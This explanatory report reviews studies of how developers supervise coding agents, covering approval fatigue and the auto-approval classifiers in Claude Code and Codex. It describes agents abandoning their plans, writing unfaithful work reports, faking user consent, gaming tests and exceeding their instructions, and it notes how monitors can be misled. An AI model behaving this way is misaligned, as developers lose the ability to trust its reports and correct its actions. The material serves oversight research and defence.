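Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most rarely followed the agent's reasoning or log while it worked. They checked afterwards, and used four shortcuts:

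- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the language or library.

The first shortcut is risky because agents in SWE-chat abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. The third can lead developers to check the agent's work against the agent's own account. One developer skimmed the reasoning and closing summary to see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Another read every line because colleagues relied on them to know the code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, which needed less close monitoring.

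In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers use a coding agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Three read the plan closely. Once the agent began writing and running code, two looked away from the screen, and a third said, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, without access to the code, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did. A good reviewer doesn't need to remember the number of functions, and four people doing one task can't show how common this behaviour is.

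In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on whether people catch actual errors. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. People with stronger Python skills did better, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

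Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Whether a better display helps

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to improve the display itself. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary text log. One participant believed its statement that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket contained only two.

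The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is only rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

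In the third study, the researchers tested a new interface built around the checklist against the ordinary log:

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

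The improvement in accuracy comes from two of the 48 judgements made with each interface. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so they caught no more errors with the new one. The whole gain came from their rejecting two fewer correct answers.

The checklist also repeated the agent's mistakes, because the researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist did too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have added to people's confidence. The study had only 12 participants, so the increase in confidence is itself uncertain, but a clearer display of an unfaithful record could easily mislead people more.

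### Careful review of code, less careful review of actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's finished code don't always read its approval prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

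Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four risky types of action, including destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. But 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The survey relies on self-reported habits and does not show why these two groups differ.

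### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading prompts. If 99 of every 100 prompts are harmless, a perfectly careful developer will approve 99. A better test is to insert a request that the developer should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one clearly dangerous command partway through the session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it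 appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they may have assumed that nothing important was at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support its case for automatic approval. Developers working on their own projects may do better, but no comparable figure is available for them.

The effect of attention is easy to calculate. If a developer answers n prompts a day, r is the share that the developer should refuse, and c is the chance of catching one of those, then

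bad approvals per day = n × r × (1 − c)

Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and should refuse one of them. Over 20 working days, that makes 20 dangerous requests:

| Level of attention | Chance of catching one | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout (an assumed figure) | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 1 | 19 |

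On these assumptions, a developer who selects "Yes" without reading is right 99 times out of 100. When "Yes" is wrong, the harm may not appear until much later, so the developer gets little feedback to break the habit. Reading 100 prompts at 20 seconds each takes about 33 minutes. If the tool showed only ten prompts, including the dangerous one, the developer could spend more than three minutes on each in the same total time. A tool that prompts for almost everything, as Weng's Consent Integrity prototype would, makes careful reading much harder to sustain.

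Many developers avoid the interruptions by turning prompts off. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python to run anything, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

People supervise coding tools differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data that new users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of steps. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. But they often have to notice problems from the same progress updates and summaries whose accuracy is in doubt.

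### What the deciding model sees

With automatic approval, fixed rules or a second model determine which actions can go ahead, and the tool asks a person only about the rest. Claude Code's auto mode first applies the rules that forbid an action or require a prompt, then runs the classifier. It also sets aside rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, because they would bypass the classifier.

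The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project, but not ordinary edits inside it. Anthropic leaves those edits out because developers can review them through version control. However, auto mode does not automatically approve writes to certain protected paths.

So in the login task, neither a person nor the classifier reviews the edit to auth.py before the harness writes it. If the new text extends the token's lifetime to thirty days, the developer has to find the change afterwards.

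Codex's equivalent, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, applies when the agent wants to leave its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without asking. A second Codex agent then decides whether to allow the action. The two products give their reviewing models different information:

| Information | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
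| The proposed action | Yes | Yes |
| Messages the agent wrote for the user | No | Yes |
| Results of earlier tool calls | No | Yes, where relevant |
| The agent's raw reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic removes the agent's messages, along with descriptions such as "Run the test suite", from the classifier's input so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. For example, the agent might falsely write that the user had already agreed to a deletion. The classifier still receives the user's own messages, which would show no such agreement. Its decision therefore does not depend on whether the agent's prose is faithful.

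This protection also limits what the classifier can check. If an agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. Codex's reviewer can check the result of the lookup, but it also reads what the agent wrote about that result, so a misleading description could influence it.

When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

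Neither reviewing model reads the raw reasoning, although Baker and colleagues' monitor caught far more test cheating when it read the reasoning as well as the actions. Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as a separate, complementary safeguard.

### The case for and against automatic approval

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of automatic approval with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Without Auto-review, a person would have had to answer prompts for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials, so only three actions reached the user.

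A developer who receives three questions instead of 720 has time to read them. Fewer questions also suit many developers. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with larger decisions, although they may reject a plan simply because they want a different approach. None of these figures shows directly that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

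The evidence that filtering actions helps is stronger. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, in which the strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943.

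The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Less obvious dangers are harder to detect, and in an earlier test the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

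OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of similar overreach. The two companies tested their own products on different cases, so the figures do not show which is safer. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn that it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

Anthropic found that, among sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Developers choose which mode to use, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

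Automatic approval also leaves the developer to check that the code is correct. These systems screen for particular kinds of danger, which do not include an edit that makes the login test pass without repairing the login.

### What a developer can check

A developer can check a session without asking the vendor for the model's hidden reasoning. The checks below are listed from most to least value for the effort. None of the studies above compared them, so the order is a judgment based on what each check covers and how long it takes.

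**The version-control diff.** The developer should save a commit, a recorded version of the project, before the agent starts. A diff between that commit and the finished files shows every changed line in the files Git tracks, whether the agent used an editing tool or a script. In the login task, it would reveal the thirty-day token lifetime. A plain `git diff`, without that commit specified, can miss changes the agent has already committed. `git status` lists new, untracked files, but it normally leaves out files that Git is configured to ignore, such as those holding local settings or passwords. The diff also does not show whether the code works, and 55% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

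**Files changed outside the project.** An agent with enough access can alter a shell's startup file, a scheduled task or its own permission settings, none of which normally appears in the project's diff. A developer can look for such changes by creating an empty marker file before the session, then searching the home folder for files modified after it. The results will include files changed by other programs. The search will not show deleted files, uploads or changes to remote services, and a program can alter a file's modification time to hide the change from the search.

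Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agent actions. Reading a whole action log is slow, but a developer can search it for commands that delete, upload, install or push something. The log can also show that the agent read a file of passwords, which the diff would not show. But it cannot show everything a script did, and a fault in the vendor's harness, which writes the log, can leave gaps.

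Before rerunning the tests, the developer should check the diff for changes to them. The developer should then run them in a fresh copy of the project, where files left over from the session cannot affect the result. This checks the agent's claim that the tests pass, but not whether they cover the right things. Every hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the supplied checks. For the login bug, the developer needs a test that runs for more than an hour or temporarily gives the token a much shorter lifetime.

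The agent's reasoning summaries, progress updates and work report are most useful as a guide to what needs checking. They may include a doubt or a reason that appears nowhere else, but the text alone can't confirm the claims in it. More than a third of the randomly chosen reports in SWE-chat contained at least one unfaithful claim. If the agent reports that logins now last more than an hour, but no test ran that long, the developer knows to run one that does.
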